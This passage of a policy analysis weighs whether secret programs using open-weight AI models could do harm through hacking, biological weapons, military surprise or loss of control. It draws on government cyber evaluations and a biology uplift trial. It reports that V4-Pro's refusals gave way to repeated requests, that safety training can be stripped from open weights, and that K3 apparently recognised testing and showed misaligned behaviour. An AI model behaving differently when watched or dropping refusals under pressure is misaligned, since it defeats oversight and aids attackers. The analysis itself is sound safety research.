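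The second is to let such models exist but stop them from spreading, through tighter security at AI companies, company policies, and rules or norms against releasing the weights. The closest precedent Scher gives is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, which added some hacking software to its control list in 2013. A hidden project needs both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model, so keeping the weights from it would help even if inspectors missed some chips. But a well-resourced state might steal the weights, so restrictions on release would do more to stop small groups than governments.

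It would also be hard to restrict research ability without restricting much else. The agents in the test by Kirgis and colleagues succeeded at programming, repairing software and running experiments, the same skills that make open models useful to ordinary businesses and scientists. A 5 percent limit on code could make a model worse at all three. IFP, which supports some preparation for automated AI research, says policy should slow the spread of existing capabilities as little as possible and avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

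Restrictions on open release could also concentrate power. IFP worries that a leading company could automate its research and build a growing advantage over the public, whose models would be much weaker. The restrictions would widen that gap and leave independent researchers with fewer capable models to examine for dangers. Supporters could reply that outsiders can study a model under supervision without getting a copy.

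A ban on releasing open models would achieve little unless their main producers agreed to it. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so an American rule would mainly remove American models from those a secret program could use. A ban would also have to take effect before a capable model was released, because nobody could recall the copies afterwards. If regulators waited for proof that an open model could do original research, a secret program might already have the model.

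## Whether matching open models is enough for dangerous uses

A secret program that never surpasses the best open models can still do serious harm if the models it downloads are already dangerous enough for its purpose.

Some harms need only a fixed level of capability. If a model can guide an attacker through a flaw in a hospital's software, better models protect the hospital only if somebody has already used one to fix the flaw. Other harms need a lead over somebody else. A surprise attack works only if the other side hasn't prepared for it, and defences are hard to break if their owners have already checked them with equally good tools. To create a risk that people lose control of an AI system more capable than any yet built, a program has to surpass the best closed models as well as the best open ones.

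### Wider access and higher performance

As AI gets cheaper, a program gets closer to a fixed level of capability without necessarily gaining a lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe a model's performance, p, as the result of two conversions:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts money into computation, and f_a converts computation into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better methods improve f_a.

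These improvements make a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). Training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The improvements also mean that the same money buys a better model (the performance effect), so the biggest spenders usually stay ahead and discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

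A program can cause a fixed-level harm once its performance reaches some threshold X. For a harm that needs a lead, its performance must exceed its rival's by some margin D. If both sides improve by ten points, the program gets ten points closer to X but no closer to D.

A dangerous capability would spread fairly slowly if every program had to train its own model. Using the earlier assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a hidden program with a hundredth of a leading company's compute would be more than four years behind. At the sixfold rate, it would be about two and a half years behind. But open models are only months behind closed ones, so the program can usually download what it needs much sooner than it could train it.

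Pilz and colleagues also note that capabilities can appear abruptly even when performance rises smoothly. A single release might therefore enable a program that relies on downloaded models to do some harm it could not do the day before.

### Hacking with a downloaded model

The best evidence on open models and fixed-level harms is about hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The study compared two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models to see which they matched.

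In one test, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest suited people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the eight hardest needed ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months before it. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. An attacker who has already gained a foothold must complete 32 steps to take over the network. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking.

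AISI summarised the lag as 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The range seems to understate V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network, which must have been more than seven months. AISI gives that test less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or is just bad at following a long plan.

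Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the larger gap on the network as a sign of a general weakness in open models. He wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that they can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than proprietary models. Clark has a commercial interest in this claim because Anthropic sells proprietary models, but the private tests of other skills described earlier also show a larger gap.

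AISI warns readers not to apply its result to other capabilities. It also says the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

### An open model finishes the simulated attack

Closed models first completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in April 2026, and an open model did so about three months later. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, a few days before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

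K3 was still well behind the closed models. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. One of those American models finished in six of its ten attempts and another in seven. K3 finished in only one of ten, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, vulnerable and weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure an attack route existed.

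K3 did much worse when it had to attack well-made software. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and the model has to turn each one into a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent overall, with credit for partial progress, but never achieved the most serious result, running whatever code the attacker chooses. The best closed models did that for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

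In July 2026, a program that matched the open frontier could probably attack badly defended networks but not reliably break into a modern browser. This may have changed within months. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, and in the company's own test of finding and exploiting recently discovered flaws, the model solved 81.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 33.3 percent for K3. These figures come from *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a Belarusian news report on kv.by.

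Moonshot had tried to limit that improvement by removing material about hacking from the model's training text and practice tasks while keeping general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that a similar version without this filtering scored 90.5 percent. On these figures, filtering prevented only about a sixth of the gain over K3. A program seeking the model best at hacking might not have chosen K3.1 Pro anyway, because DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test.

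IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives K3.1 Pro a score of 74.7 on ExploitBench, compared with 91 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100 for GPT-6 Astra. This Chinese news report seems to reproduce Moonshot's own results. K3's 32 percent came from the government test, and Moonshot may not have used the same conditions, so comparing the two scores doesn't reliably show how much the model improved.

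No government institute or outside group seems to have published its own test of K3.1 Pro's hacking or biological abilities. If Moonshot's results are right, the July assessment of K3 now underestimates what a program can do with a downloaded model.

### Biological weapons

Most of the evidence on biology concerns closed models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless.

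Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

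AI seemed to help with some of the work. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of that group completed the step. When they combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling living cells is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

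The trial can't rule out a large effect on the core tasks, because so few people finished them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers provided a working laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and some of the tasks were simpler than real ones.

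The trial's main limit is that its models all date from mid-2025. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August, when the trial was nearly over. On Epoch AI's general index, an open model passed GPT-5 in April 2026. The trial may therefore indicate roughly what a beginner could do with an open model from that spring, if models' biological skill keeps pace with their general ability. It is a much weaker guide to the models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case.

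The trial also provides little evidence about a state program, which would employ trained biologists. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so AI may help them more than it helps beginners. By December 2025, models beat people with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and working out why experiments had failed, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Such tests can't establish how much a model would speed up work in a real laboratory.

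### What the best closed models can do in biology

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* explains that a model now reaches CB-2 only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

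In September 2026 Anthropic decided to treat Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the model still had several of the weaknesses that kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2, and that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce experts.

This is a company judging its own product, and outsiders can check only part of the evidence. MCNAIR reviewed the equivalent decision on Mythos 5.1 and found that it relied on tests that need a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May. Such tests are generally still at an early stage. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that developers often don't explain how they ran them, which may keep dangerous details from spreading but makes the results hard to verify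 or compare.

If Anthropic is right about Opus 5.5, open models are probably not at CB-2 either, unless they are unexpectedly good at biology. It is less clear whether they have reached CB-1. *CB Threat Models* reports that Anthropic thought Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had probably crossed that threshold. If open models trail by 4 to 10 months in this field too, they would reach it between August 2026 and February 2027. AISI warned against this kind of estimate, which applies a measured gap to a field where nobody has measured it.

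K3.1 Pro scored 80.6 on the biology test BioMysteryBench and Opus 5.5 scored 81.9, according to the table of K3.1 Pro's results. The test doesn't measure weapons work, but the scores give no sign that open models are especially weak in biology.

### Defenders have the models too

One reply to these concerns is that defenders can download the same models and often have access to better ones. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their best models to find flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

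Suppose a company's software has 100 unknown flaws and an attacker's model can find 60 of them. If the company hasn't searched for flaws, the attacker can use all 60. If the company has used an equally good model to find and fix a random 60 of the 100, the attacker is left with 24, the 40 percent of its finds that the company missed. If the company used a better model and fixed 90, only 6 are left. In this example, searching at all helps the company more than using the better model. If both sides use the same model, they may tend to find the same flaws, which would leave the attacker with fewer than 24.

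But an attacker may need only one flaw, and defenders still have to fix the flaws they find. Hospitals and small companies often run old software that nobody maintains, and four to seven months isn't long to replace it. So better defensive models could protect large technology companies well while leaving many other organisations open to attack by a program that only matches open models.

Ordinary defenders also can't always use the full ability of closed models. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for their tests, but the public versions have them on. Anthropic is still trying to reduce how many legitimate requests Opus 5.5's safeguards block. A hospital's security staff might therefore get less help from a closed model than its test scores suggest, while a secret program can use an open model without restrictions.

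Defence is probably harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that the field may strongly favour attackers, because even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for something a weaker model helped design. A cure would also have to be tested, manufactured and distributed, which takes far longer than sending out a software update.

A halt on AI development would help defenders in some ways and hurt them in others. Pilz and colleagues describe what happens when a technology reaches a performance ceiling, where the leaders can't improve any further and smaller developers slowly catch up. A halt would impose such a ceiling by law. The companies' models would stop improving, while a secret program could keep getting more out of the models it had. Defenders would have years to fix old software, and they would still have far more chips than the secret program to run existing models. But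 in a field that favours attackers, they couldn't count on better models arriving in time.

### What attackers still lack

Attackers also need materials, skill and hardware. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs a laboratory and supplies, which the trial provided to its participants. A hacker has to get into a network before K3's success on The Last Ones becomes relevant.

An allowance for unmonitored hardware that is defined by computing speed alone wouldn't stop a small group from running K3.1 Pro. The model takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes in compressed form, according to IT之家. Scher and colleagues would leave sixteen H100s unmonitored. At 80 gigabytes each, those have 1.28 terabytes of memory, slightly too little for even the compressed version. But an H200 does the same number of operations per second and has 141 gigabytes, so sixteen of them could easily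 hold the compressed version.

States already have all these things, so some people doubt that downloading a model adds much to what they can do. A government with an experienced hacking agency can already attack weakly defended networks, and some governments have run biological weapons programs without AI. For such a state, an open model would mainly replace labour. A full attempt at The Last Ones with GLM-5.2 costs about $46 by AISI's estimate, while a human expert would need around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 doesn't finish the attack, but a model that cost about the same and finished one attempt in ten would let an agency attack many more targets than its staff could handle.

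Programs with money and laboratories but few specialists may gain the most from a model's advice. A beginner may be unable to use it, and a leading military power may not need it. A smaller government could have competent engineers who can follow good instructions but have never worked on a weapon, and the trial did not test people like them.

### Safeguards and recalls

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. If those scientists had run an open model on their own machines, its developer would have had no way to notice.

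AISI explains that people with a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse dangerous requests, but this wasn't necessary in the tests described above. V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks but attempted them after being asked again a few times. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks in its evaluation.

Moonshot's filtering of K3.1 Pro might last longer, because a program can restore the missing knowledge only through training. But an intelligence agency would have its own records of past operations to train on, and Cursor needed less than two months to turn an earlier Kimi model into a much better programmer. Since K3.1 Pro already solves 81 percent of Moonshot's test, the extra training might not be worthwhile.

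Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, even if researchers find a year later that it is dangerous in a way nobody tested. The developer of a closed model can update it for every customer, but a secret program that has downloaded an open model can ignore any update. Each open release therefore permanently raises the minimum that a secret program can do, and governments can respond only by strengthening defences or controlling the other things an attacker needs.

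Governments have begun to consider acting before release. The Indian Express reports that in October 2026 China proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict tools that find software flaws. It isn't clear how the rules would apply to a general-purpose model that anyone can download and that happens to be good at hacking. They would also do little about a secret program inside China.

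### Harms that need a lead

Matching open models doesn't give a program a lead over a rival that uses closed ones. Pilz and colleagues note that a small advantage in performance can bring very large rewards when one side can win only at the other's expense, as in trading and lawsuits. War is probably similar, and there a state with an open model would be at a disadvantage against a rival with a better closed one.

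However, a harm that depends on having a lead requires a lead over the target, which may be far behind the open frontier. A neighbouring country might have few chips and an army that hasn't adopted AI. A state that merely matches open models could surprise that army, perhaps with better planning or by disabling its communications. The parity argument compares the secret program with the open frontier, so it is reassuring only about targets that make full use of open models.

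A state could also gain a lead in how it uses a model. Lockheed built a stealth aircraft from a theory that its Soviet rivals had published, and a state might likewise think of a military use for an open model before anyone else does. Its rivals would have the same model but no defence against that use. Public tests of AI models measure skills such as hacking, and there is little public evidence on how large an advantage AI would give one army over another.

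### Losing control

A program that only runs downloaded models can't create a system more capable than any yet built, because the leading companies already run better models. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 outperforms the best open models on most general tests, and Anthropic rates its risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) as low.

A secret program might still run a weaker model less safely than Anthropic would. Anthropic monitors what its models do, and a secret program might not. It might also remove a model's safety training to make it more obedient, then run thousands of copies with little supervision. Such a program could have an accident with a model that would be harmless if handled more carefully, though the accident would probably be less severe than one involving a system more capable than any that people have experience with.

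Outsiders also know little about how reliably open models follow their users' intentions. Anzen Research, an independent safety auditor, tested K3 in two configurations and found that the rates of misaligned and persuasive behaviour differed several-fold between them. K3 showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in nearly every test, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

### Where parity is enough

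The table gives a judgement for each harm, based on the evidence available in early December 2026.

| Harm | Is matching open models enough? | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks on weakly defended networks | Yes, at least sometimes, for a program that can get inside | tests against active defenders |
| Attacks on well-defended software | Not with K3, possibly with K3.1 Pro | an outside test of K3.1 Pro |
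| Known biological or chemical weapons | Unclear, and it depends on the program's laboratory and staff | biological tests of open models, and a trial with 2026 models |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Probably not | outside checks of the companies' own judgements |
| Surprising a rival that uses closed models | Probably not, unless the program finds a new use | almost any public evidence |
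| Surprising a country that has barely adopted AI | Possibly | almost any public evidence |
| Losing control of a system beyond any yet built | No, the program would have to go further | reliable tests of how open models behave without supervision |

The limit on borrowing therefore protects most against harms that need a large lead or an entirely new capability, and least against attacks on badly maintained networks, where the program only needs to be ahead of the people running them.

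Governments could fill some of these gaps quickly. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 a week after its launch, and they could use the same tests to check whether K3.1 Pro is as good as Moonshot says. A new biology trial would take longer. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended, and in that time open models can catch up with closed models newer than those in the trial.
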